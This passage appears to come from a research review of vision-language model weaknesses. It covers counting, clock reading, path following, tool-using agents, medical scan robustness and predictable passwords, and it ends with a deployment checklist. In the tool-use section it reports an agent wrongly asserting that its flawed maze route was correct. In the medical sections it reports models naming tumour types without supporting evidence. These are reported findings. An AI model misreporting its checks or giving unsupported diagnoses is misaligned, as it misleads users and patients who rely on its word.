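Shifman and Weiss also reduced the problem without retraining. Their method scores every possible crop of a picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. When the picture moves by one pixel, the best crop usually moves with it, so the network receives the same pixels. The method fails when the movement brings a higher-scoring crop into view or pushes the best one out.

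For DINOv2, the share of images whose internal summary changed under at least one one-pixel shift fell from about 38% to 5%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. For OpenCLIP, the share fell from 43% to 5%. The method was not tested in complete vision-language models. But it works only on pixels, so any flips it removed there would disappear without any change to the model's random numbers.

Models' preferences for certain numbers grow with instruction tuning. As Jang and colleagues added more of the weight changes from instruction tuning to Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. Nobody appears to have tested whether the same weight changes affect how often a model's answer flips when an image is shifted.

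A shared cause is more plausible for another visual error, in which a model shown an altered picture gives the count that fits the familiar version. Like a favourite number, this count tends to recur when the question is repeated, and in both cases a learned preference seems to determine the answer late in the language model. The similarity doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, because the preference overrides a correct answer in the picture task and a request to have no preference in the number task.

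Visual errors made up more of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam than expected from the number of prompts with images. This is easier to explain if much of the problem is specific to visual information, because a general fault in producing answers should also cause many errors in text.

The untested-behaviour hypothesis is compatible with all of this. Wani and colleagues found that sideways shifts changed many more answers than could be seen from the accuracy score, so two unrelated faults could both have gone unnoticed in ordinary testing.

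### A test that would decide

Researchers would first measure both failures in many open models. They would record how often a small image shift changes the answer with sampling off, and how far it moves the probabilities. For text-only requests for a random number, they would calculate the probability of every number, as Ansari did, and measure how far the distribution is from even. They would also have to account for each model's size, family and general accuracy.

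A standard test would need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Models from one family share much of their training, so they count as fewer independent cases.

A correlation between the two failures wouldn't show that they share a cause, because a developer that tests its models more thoroughly might reduce both even if their causes are separate. The second step would therefore be to train a model to avoid one failure and measure whether the other also becomes less frequent.

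Researchers could train one copy of a vision-language model on text-only requests until its choices matched the stated odds, and train a control copy on the same amount of other text. In the opposite experiment, they would train a copy to give the same answers when pictures are shifted, with its visual encoder frozen so that only the language side could adapt. The crop-selection method would not work here because it can't affect a text-only request.

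| Hypothesis | Failures correlated across models? | Does removing one failure reduce the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Common fault | Yes | Yes, in both directions |
| Separate faults | Not necessarily | No |
| Untested behaviour only | Possibly, if some developers test for both | No |

The training could also make the model less confident on every task. Its probabilities would then change less when a picture moved, and its random choices would become more even, but the same answers could still flip. The training would be evidence of a common fault only if it reduced the flips without lowering accuracy on the original pictures.

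## Whether newer models, longer reasoning and tools remove the failures

Newer models, longer reasoning or tools may remove these failures, whatever their cause. A higher score on one test doesn't show that they have, because a model may match people on that test without having the general skill behind it, and then make the same kind of mistake on the next test. Showing that a whole class of failure is gone requires good results on new questions of the same kind.

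### The case that the failures are narrow and shrinking

Optimists argue that trivial failures look more common than they are because they are surprising and so attract attention, and that developers usually fix them soon after somebody points them out. The way researchers build tests also makes failures look more common. Humanity's First Exam, for example, kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

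The software developer Simon Willison similarly objected in July 2024 to the title *Vision language models are blind*. He found the failures that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues had reported interesting and useful, but thought that trouble with seven mostly geometric tasks didn't justify a word as sweeping as "blind". He pointed out that language models also miscounted letters and were still useful. The later probe results support part of his objection, since the encoders had captured whether the circles touched.

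Clock reading is one failure that shrank quickly. Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, testing 11 models and five people on 180 analogue clock faces. The model has to judge whether a clock shows a valid time and, if so, report it. It then has to add or subtract time, turn a hand or convert the time to another zone. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, models that read the time correctly almost always got these calculations right, so the difficulty was in reading the face.

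The table tracks the best score over the next year. The second row comes from an undated leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, and the third from Agarwal's *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (2026), a news summary of Stanford University's AI Index. The last row comes from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

| Date | Best model | Accuracy | People |
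|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| Undated | Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 39.4% | 90.7% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 90.7% |

Newer models don't account for all of the rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% at launch but 18.9% on the undated leaderboard, perhaps because of a rerun and expansion of the benchmark that Illingworth mentions. Even starting from 18.9%, the best models have closed about two thirds of the gap to human accuracy, but GPT-5.6 Sol Max still misreads one clock in three.

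Illingworth attributes the quick progress to the task itself, since every clock has one right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like. A smaller experiment in *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) supports this. Qwen3-VL-4B read 16.8% of clean clock pictures to within a minute before training designed for reading dials, and 67.2% after it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger commercial model, read 22.0%.

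The trained model still made large mistakes. Its average error was about 24 minutes even though 78% of its readings were within five minutes, so the rest must have been wrong by more than an hour and a half on average. Errors that large are more likely to come from confusing the hands than from slightly misjudging an angle.

Other visual skills have improved even faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a computer screen. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. The score for transcribing printed string quartets rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Reading a note depends on its exact height on the staff, which is hard to preserve in words. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 73.4% without tools on Chartography, a chart-reading test, up from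 44.8% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% and Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5%.

### ActiveVision

Models did far worse on ActiveVision, a July 2026 test that requires a person to look at several parts of a picture in turn. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, built its 17 tasks around shapes, positions and paths that a short description can't capture. Their idea is close to Chen and colleagues' verbalization bottleneck.

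Code generated each figure, so its exact answer was known, and an image generator then redrew the figure as a realistic scene. For instance, tangled loops became ropes on driftwood. The test has 85 items, five for each task, and accepts only exact answers. Three people answered every item without help. The table groups the tasks by what they require.

| What the task requires | Example | Tasks | People | GPT-5.5 |
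|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning the whole picture | Count the closed loops in a tangle | 5 | 95% | 12% |
| Following a path | List the labelled points along a rope | 5 | 100% | 4% |
| Comparing details | Count the exact copies of a given outline | 7 | 94% | 14% |
| All tasks | | 17 | 96.1% | 10.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with nine correct answers, but got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.9%, Claude Fable 5 3.5%, and two Claude Opus models 4.7% and 2.4%. The people took about 34 seconds per item.

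On the three path-following tasks that asked for an ordered list, no model listed a whole path correctly in any of 18 complete runs, which covered several models and reasoning settings. Most answers contained a mistake within the first one or two steps. When counting, the models missed a larger share of the objects as the number of objects rose.

The sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score runs from about 6% to 19%. The gap between it and people is beyond doubt, but the ranking of the models is uncertain. Results for single tasks are even less certain because each task has only five items. A model with a 45% chance of getting each item right would get all five wrong about 5% of the time, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a model can never do the task.

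The people's scores suggest that the redrawing changed few, if any, of the right answers. The objection about choosing questions that models fail also applies less here, because Zhang and colleagues took five examples of each task from a generator instead of searching for ones that models got wrong, though they did choose the tasks. A fairer objection is that the models tested are now several versions old. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published ActiveVision or ClockBench scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

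### Longer reasoning

More reasoning barely helped on ActiveVision or with counting objects in pictures in Humanity's First Exam. On ActiveVision, raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting increased its correct answers from two to nine but made each item almost a hundred times as expensive. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve even at 31 times the cost. GPT-5.5 also got two items right when it received the questions without the pictures, as many as it got with the pictures and no reasoning.

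On two tasks that ask which parts of a pair of pictures differ, reasoning changed the type of mistake GPT-5.5 made. Without reasoning, it missed 73% of the differences and wrongly reported a difference in 21% of the identical parts. At the three highest reasoning settings, it never reported a difference, so it missed all the real ones but made no false reports. Zhang and colleagues interpret "no difference" as a safe default for a model that can't make out the details. If they are right, more reasoning made GPT-5.5 more cautious but didn't improve its perception of those details.

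On the undated ClockBench leaderboard, some reasoning models score far below related models that answer more directly. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 39.4% in its Instruct version and 14.4% in its Thinking version. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. These models were trained separately, so reasoning may not have lowered the scores. The later rise to 50.6% and 66.7% came from models at high reasoning settings, which shows that long reasoning is compatible with good clock reading.

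### Why agents miss their tools' errors

Tools can remove a failure completely if they take over the part that the model does badly. For example, a properly seeded program can draw random numbers without being affected by the model's preferences. Pictures are harder, because the program first has to extract the right lines and shapes from the pixels, and someone has to notice when it fails.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with coding agents, models that can write programs, run them and look at the results over many steps. They gave each agent only the picture and the question.

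| Agent | Without tools | With tools | Path-following items solved with tools | Time per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 1 of 25 | 12.5 minutes | $2.74 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 3 of 25 | 14.7 minutes | $4.23 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 10 of 25 | 13.9 minutes | $7.63 |

The gains were much larger than those from reasoning alone. The agents improved most at comparing details, where they solved 43% to 66% of the items, because a program can cut out a shape and measure how well it matches another. No agent correctly counted the loops in any of the five tangles.

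One of the agents' mistakes shows how a program can fail without any warning. The task was to count the areas enclosed by strands joined at beads. For a connected network drawn without crossings, the number of enclosed areas is

F = E − V + 1,

where E is the number of strands and V the number of beads. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the right answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent's program confused the beads and strands with the texture of the cobblestones and found only 67 strands and 56 beads. The formula then gave 67 − 56 + 1 = 12. The program had missed 22 parts of the network, but the two errors largely cancelled out and left a believable answer.

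The agent has to compare the program's output with the original picture to catch such a mistake. In a maze task, an agent's program misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path and joined two unconnected openings. The agent looked at the result and wrote that the route never crossed a hedge. A person could have seen the error at a glance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tools move the difficulty from solving the task to checking the program, and that weak vision affects both.

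But checking a finished drawing should usually be easier than solving the task from scratch, which may be why the agents gained as much as they did. A model with slightly better vision might catch many more of the mistakes in its programs, so scores with tools could rise faster than scores without them.

### Marking each object while counting

Children learn to count larger groups by pointing at each object in turn. In October 2026, *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues) tested whether this also helps models. A model could place a numbered tag at any point in a picture and then see the tagged picture. In some versions it could also zoom in, grey out objects it had counted or add a grid. None of these tools could recognise objects, so the model had to find them itself.

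The researchers tested nine models on black dots on a white background and on two sets of photographs. For five of these models, the table compares plain answers with answers given after tagging.

| Model | Up to 60 dots: plain | Tagged | Photographs, 2–10 objects: plain | Tagged | Photographs, 8–80 objects: plain | Tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 94% | 89% | 87% | 52% | 45% |
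| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 62% | 74% | 82% | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 36% | 66% | 79% | 25% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 18% | 67% | 66% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 50% | 71% | 71% | 23% | 22% |

Nine models and three sets of pictures gave 27 comparisons. Tagging clearly helped in two, Flash-Lite on dots and Qwen3-VL-32B on photographs with few objects. It clearly hurt in four, all on dots. The other 21 differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

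Much of the harm came from misplaced tags. In a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image, Gemini 3.7 Flash's tags would typically land less than two pixels from the centre of an object, but GPT-5 mini's would land about 40 pixels away. In crowded photographs, even models that placed tags accurately skipped objects. Flash-Lite missed 38 of every 100 objects and tagged only about four of every 100 twice.

Models also rarely checked their tags. After seeing the first set, Flash-Lite added more tags in only 17% of attempts. On a smaller set of pictures, a prompt to check for missed objects lowered its accuracy from 45.5% to 39.9%, because the model tended to make a new estimate in words instead of looking at the picture again.

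However, Jia and colleagues also found that some models can notice a mistake in their own marks. When the researchers secretly removed one correct tag before returning the picture, Gemini 3.7 Flash put it back in 84% of attempts, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. Models that place marks accurately usually notice a missing tag on a clear object, which is much easier to spot than a wrong turn in a tangle. The failure to catch tool errors on ActiveVision therefore doesn't extend to every task.

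Writing out the steps had mixed effects as well. It raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on the crowded photographs from 23% to 41% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's on dots from 52% to 22%. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at least 80% accurate up to about 150 dots when it answered directly, but only up to 80 when it wrote out the steps. In its 30 written answers for 80 or more dots, it counted row by row in six and got all six right. In the other 24, it added up estimates for each region and got only eight right.

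Tagging didn't make the answers much more stable either. Flash-Lite gave the same count for a picture and its mirror image 36% of the time without tags and 39% with them. Some of the disagreement is random variation, since repeated tagging of the same dot pictures gave the same count only 65% of the time. The models all ran at low reasoning effort, and none came from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 series, so newer models may benefit more from the same tools.

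### Old tests and new tests

How GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compares with people depends heavily on which questions it is asked. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared it and five rivals with people and specialised programs on 55 benchmarks. The model matched people at reading text (98.1% against 98.0%) and at spatial reasoning about flat pictures (96.0% against 95.8%), but at counting it scored 82.7% against 94.0% for people. Extra reasoning and specialist tools closed some of the remaining gaps but not others.

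The same model did much worse on a test from November 2026. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions, each of which three people had to answer correctly. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of eight models, but solved only 65.6% of the questions overall, 58.0% of those on reading text and 27.5% of those on counting. A question counted as solved if the model got it right in any of three attempts, so GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts on 72.5% of the counting questions.

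Su and colleagues had removed questions that models already answered reliably, and such a filter can make a good model look bad. Let a be a model's accuracy on all valid questions and s the share that the researchers remove. If the model could answer every removed question, its accuracy on the rest is

a′ = (a − s) / (1 − s).

A model that answers 98% of questions correctly would score only 60% if 95% of the questions, all ones it got right, were removed. Like Humanity's First Exam, HumanSightBench therefore can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, but it contains nearly a thousand easy questions that GPT-6 Astra never solved. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 10.7% of the counting questions, so the newer model improved substantially even on this filtered set.

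Models have also become better at following paths, but they are still unreliable. *Seeing the Invisible* (November 2026), a study of radio signals, found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol read maps of signal strength correctly about nine times in ten. When they had to work out whether a signal's path was direct or involved a single wall, Astra was right 76.5% of the time and Sol 61.8%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

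| Task | Best evidence of success | Evidence of remaining failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | GPT-6 Astra matches people on older tests | 58.0% on HumanSightBench | Older tests solved, failures moved to a new one |
| Judging positions in flat pictures | GPT-6 Astra matches people on older tests | Many position errors across models in Humanity's First Exam | Older tests solved, failures moved to a new one |
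| Counting | Gemini 3.7 Flash counts up to 60 dots perfectly | 27.5% on HumanSightBench for GPT-6 Astra | One simple test solved, the class of failure not |
| Reading clocks | 66.7% on ClockBench | People score 90.7% | Test not solved, but rapid progress |
| Following paths | 76.5% on radio paths for GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 25 ActiveVision items for the best agent | Neither test solved |
| Drawing random numbers | Code with a suitable seed works | Models' own choices remain uneven | Class of failure solved only with a tool |

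The optimists are right that a specific failure can shrink quickly once developers can generate training examples and measure progress, but their argument is weaker for counting. BlindTest drew attention to counting failures in July 2024, and more than two years later the best model in HumanSightBench still missed most of the counting questions. Training on one kind of picture covers much less of the problem for counting than for clock reading, because clocks vary in design but always have the same few parts, whereas objects can overlap, hide one another and look like almost anything.

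## When an answer can be trusted in use

A person who can't count six circles probably can't read a brain scan either. Many people apply the same reasoning to models and conclude that if a model fails an easy task, its success on a hard one must have been luck. Anyone who wants to use a model for real work has to decide whether that inference holds for models.

### From easy failures to hard successes

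Models score at least 80% on many hard tests, which lucky guessing can't explain. A model that guessed among five options would get 16 or more of 20 questions right less than once in ten million tries. The more serious claim is that the model succeeded by a method that won't work on the next case, such as recalling a similar question from its training data.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this claim in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

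A small set of test examples is a "keystone" for a concept if every person who correctly judges whether each of them fits the concept also judges all other examples correctly. Whether a set is a keystone therefore depends on the mistakes people make. If models make different mistakes, a model can judge the whole set correctly and still be wrong about other examples, so passing the test doesn't prove that it understands the concept.

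To test this, they asked seven models, most of them from 2024, about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example, and misjudged roughly 28% of ready-made examples, compared with the 50% they would misjudge by guessing. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models similarly solved well-known logic puzzles but tended to fail trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals.

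The labels "easy" and "hard" describe what is difficult for people, and difficulty follows a different scale for models. On *AraLingBench* (2025), an Arabic test with difficulty levels assigned by people, median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on trivia questions. On topics outside the models' knowledge, their scores stayed close to chance at every level, while the people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. The human ranking still had some value, since the models' average accuracy over all topics fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones.

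If a model fails an easy task, there is good reason to doubt its success on a harder task that requires the same skill. For example, a model that solves a famous puzzle but fails a simpler version of it probably remembered the famous puzzle's answer. But if a model miscounts circles, it may still have proved a theorem properly, because the proof doesn't require seeing circles.

The first position implies that an exam score is a poor guide to how a model will do on tasks unlike the exam. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another such sample. The reply implies that people who deploy a model can't tell from how easy a task looks whether it is safe to give the model. On either view, they need test cases that closely resemble the real work.

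A tool can also be useful without failing where people fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of calculators, which are unlike people but behave as their users expect. In the paper's experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward for a correct diagram.

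The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a gap small enough to be chance. Earlier studies had found that people judge a model as less accurate when it fails at something easy, but the failures in this experiment followed a simple pattern that participants could learn. Nobody can learn such a pattern for a model whose answer changes when a picture moves two pixels.

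### Diagnoses that change with the presentation

A deployer might rely on a good score when using a model to read medical scans, where errors can have serious consequences. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* covers 90 patients with brain tumours. Half had a glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a cancer that has spread there from elsewhere. Laboratory examination of the tissue had established each diagnosis. The models received each scan as a series of slices, typically about 20, and had to choose one of the two diagnoses or answer "UNSURE".

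The researchers then reversed the order of the slices or swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt. Neither change affects the medical evidence. In a separate test, they removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The table gives percentages of patients for scans taken with a contrast agent and for T2 scans, which highlight fluid.

| Model | Scan | Accuracy | Answer changed, slices reversed | Answer changed, diagnoses swapped | Still gave a diagnosis without the tumour slices |
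|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Contrast | 80.0% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | T2 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Contrast | 72.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | T2 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Contrast | 60.0% | 7.8% | 14.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | T2 | 45.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | Contrast | 63.6% | 23.9% | 59.1% | 76.1% |
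| MedGemma-27B | T2 | 47.8% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 27.8% |

MedGemma, which Google trained specially for medicine, was the least stable. Swapping two names in the prompt changed its answer for most patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, but it changed its answer for about one patient in five when the T2 slices were in reverse order. Some of those changes corrected a mistake, but 14.0% of its right answers on T2 scans became wrong or "UNSURE".

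The last column shows a different danger, which is that a model may give a diagnosis the scan doesn't support. A neuroradiologist examined 30 of the reduced scans without knowing the diagnoses and answered "UNSURE" for all 30, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro still named a tumour type for more than half of the contrast scans. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to answer "UNSURE" when the evidence was insufficient lowered its share of unjustified diagnoses from 26.7% to 20.0% on contrast scans and from 10.0% to 2.2% on T2 scans.

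Dedicated classifiers trained on expert-drawn tumour outlines reached 71% to 77% on contrast scans and 78% to 79% on T2 scans. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advantage on one type of scan therefore didn't carry over to the other. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because the general models had neither the outlines nor the training examples.

### False alarms from imperfect scans

Real scans also contain artefacts, which are defects caused by a patient's movement or by the equipment. For *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (2025), Cheng, Ong and colleagues added artefacts to brain scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, most of them from 2024, whether each image was normal or showed disease.

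Mild artefacts, which left the images readable, lowered average accuracy by 3% of its original value on brain scans, 9% on retinal scans and 10% on X-rays. In one example, simulated movement made models report disease in a scan they had correctly called normal, and in another, noise made them miss disease they had found before. When artefacts were added to X-rays, the Claude models detected more of the diseased images but became less accurate overall, probably because they mistook artefacts for signs of disease.

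Some image artefacts improved accuracy. For example, mild cropping raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on brain scans by 13%, perhaps because it removed blank background. Deployers therefore can't assume that a cleaner or fuller image will always give better results.

When severe artefacts made images impossible to judge, the models flagged poor quality in only 19% of brain scans, 13% of retinal scans and 12% of X-rays. The required answer format had a large effect. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of one set of severely distorted brain scans when it could answer freely, but only 5% when it had to choose a category such as "normal" or "diseased". Deployers often require a fixed format so that software can read the reply. These results suggest that the format should include an option for an unusable image. Cheng and colleagues recommend a separate quality check before diagnosis.

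### High medical scores without the picture

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) tested whether high scores on medical benchmarks depend on the images. Clinicians selected 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that require the image to answer. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image, which was sensible but gave it the lowest score, 3.4%.

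The scores without pictures apparently came from familiar combinations of questions and options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the picture fell to 20.0%, no better than guessing. With the picture, the same replacement made the task easier, and accuracy rose to 90.9%. So GPT-5 was using the pictures, but it could have given some of its correct benchmark answers without them.

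For 40 other questions, the researchers swapped the picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which is still well above guessing. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some new pictures may have been harder to interpret. Even so, anyone relying on the original score would have greatly overestimated how well the model would do on cases that differed from the published ones.

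The study's summary also includes a warning that trivial changes to the prompt flip answers, but the evidence from shuffled options is weaker. With the picture present, shuffling the options raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 70.9%. As with shifted images, individual answers may still have changed in ways the overall score doesn't show.

### Predictable exams, samples and passwords

Uneven random choices can also do damage even when no single answer looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the tests on 15 probability distributions, had six models each write 1,000 medical exam questions, one per call. In the prompt, they told the models to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. A student who knew nothing and always chose C would get more than half of those questions right. GPT-4o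 put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D.

They also had the models describe people for an image generator, with target shares for gender and ethnicity based on US census figures. GPT-4o described men in 75.0% of its texts instead of the target 49.5%, and Asian people in 33.5% instead of 6.5%. It never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20%. Llama 4 Scout described women in 97.2% of its texts, and Llama 3.3 described green coats in 96%, when seven colours should have been equally common. A training set built from such texts would be badly unbalanced.

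Passwords are a more direct security risk. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different passwords, one of them 18 times. A truly random 16-character password drawn from a set of 70 characters has 16 × log₂ 70 ≈ 98 bits of entropy. Irregular estimated about 27 bits for Claude's passwords, based on how often each character appeared at each position.

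Even the 27-bit estimate is too high, because adding up the entropy of each position ignores the links between characters, which make a password easier to guess once part of it is known. An attacker who knew which model had produced the password could first try the one it produces most often. In Irregular's sample, that guess would have been right 36% of the time, so a limit on login attempts would give little protection. The sample came from one short prompt without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own apps, so the share may differ in ordinary use.

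Agents that write and run code can use secure password generators but don't always do so. When Irregular asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to "generate" a password, it typically ran a proper generator, but when asked to "suggest" one, it typically made one up itself. Schneier (2026) points out in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* that agents acting on their own will create accounts, so predictable passwords matter even if people never ask a chatbot for one. A deployer can prevent the problem by having ordinary software create every password and blocking any that the model writes itself.

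### Stability as a warning sign

A changed answer is a warning sign even when the deployer doesn't know the correct answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on NaturalBench questions with how stable its answers were.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 78.7% |
| Same answer after every image change | 71% | 88% |
| Also the same after every rewording | 55% | 89% |
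| Also the same after translation | 43% | 91% |

(This analysis counts 71% of questions as visually stable, somewhat more than the 64% implied by the image vulnerability of 36%.) The table also implies an accuracy for the 29% of questions where an image change did alter the answer:

(78.7% − 0.71 × 88%) / 0.29 ≈ 56%.

The model's accuracy on unstable questions is close to guessing, since most questions on the test have two possible answers. A person who checked only these answers, 29% of the total, could catch about 60% of the model's errors. Rewording and translation raise accuracy by only three percentage points and leave far fewer answers that count as stable.

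The stability of small models can help predict whether a larger one is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were correct, based on how stable several open models had been on the same questions. The classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were right. At the same precision, selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence identified only 21%.

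Since Gemini was right on 82% of the questions, the classifier must have accepted about 36% of its answers (0.82 × 0.40 / 0.92). The error rate was 8% among the accepted answers and about 24% among the rest, compared with 18% overall. The classifier is useful for sorting answers, but an 8% error rate is still too high for many purposes, and training the classifier requires questions with known answers.

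Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty is less reliable. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated problems from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could identify the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings were barely related to how often they succeeded. Red herrings hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy.

### A check to run before deployment

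A deployer can combine these results into a test of a particular model on a particular task:

1. Collect several hundred inputs from the real task, including poor-quality ones, and have people establish the right answers. Public benchmark questions are a bad substitute, because the model may have seen them.
2. Run each unaltered input several times to find out how much the answer varies by chance.
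3. Make altered copies that keep the right answer, such as shifts of 4 to 16 pixels, thin borders, slight shrinking and rewordings. If the input has several images or options, change their order. A person should check that the changes are harmless for this task.
4. Compare accuracy on inputs where all the copies get the same answer with accuracy on the rest. If the first figure is high enough, accept agreed answers in use and send the others to a person.
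5. Include inputs where the relevant part is missing, and others where a change should alter the answer. A model that always gives the same answer would pass step 4 on an unbalanced set, but it would fail here.
6. After deployment, have people check a random sample of the accepted answers, and repeat the whole test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

The number of test cases limits how low an error rate the check can establish. If the error rate among accepted answers is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 accepted answers without a mistake are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. Running the model on five altered copies as well as the original also makes each answer about six times as expensive.

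The main weakness of stability as a test is that a model can be consistently wrong. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' results, 12% of the visually stable answers were wrong, and these wrong answers made up about 40% of all errors. The wrong leg counts on altered animals were also mostly the same from one run to the next. Asking a second model doesn't always help. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 commonsense questions, all eight Claude and GPT models tested missed the same three questions in every run. Only cases with known answers can reveal such errors, which is why steps 1 and 6 need people.

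### Errors over many steps

An error rate that is acceptable for one answer can be far too high for a long task. Suppose an agent has to read 50 screenshots in turn, gets each one right 98% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The chance of finishing without an error is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

To finish all 50 steps without an error 90% of the time, the agent would need an accuracy of 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8%, at each step. Checking each step can provide much of this improvement. If a check catches and corrects four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the chance of an error-free run rises to 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82%.

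In practice, errors are often correlated. If all 50 screenshots show the same form, the agent may read every one correctly or make the same mistake on all of them. At the extreme, 98% of runs would have no errors and the other 2% would have 50 each. Pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts are right, therefore predicts success on long tasks better than average accuracy does, but only if the tested prompts resemble the steps of the task.

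### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven random choices | Let code make the draw and give the model the result | The code may reuse a seed, or the agent may not run it |
| Miscounted objects | Use a detector trained to mark each object, and count the marks with code | The detector may miss hidden objects or kinds it hasn't learned |
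| Answers that flip | Ask about several altered copies and accept only agreement | Consistent errors get through |
| Costly wrong answers | Have a person review them | The reviewer may trust the model too readily |

The Go-board experiment by Pang and colleagues supports using a separate detector for counting, since adding up the detected stones worked where the complete model failed. But that case was unusually easy because the stones never overlapped. A detector for crowded photographs should be tested separately on pictures from the real task.

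Whether human review is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of a review. If the reviewer catches every error, review pays when

p × L > c.

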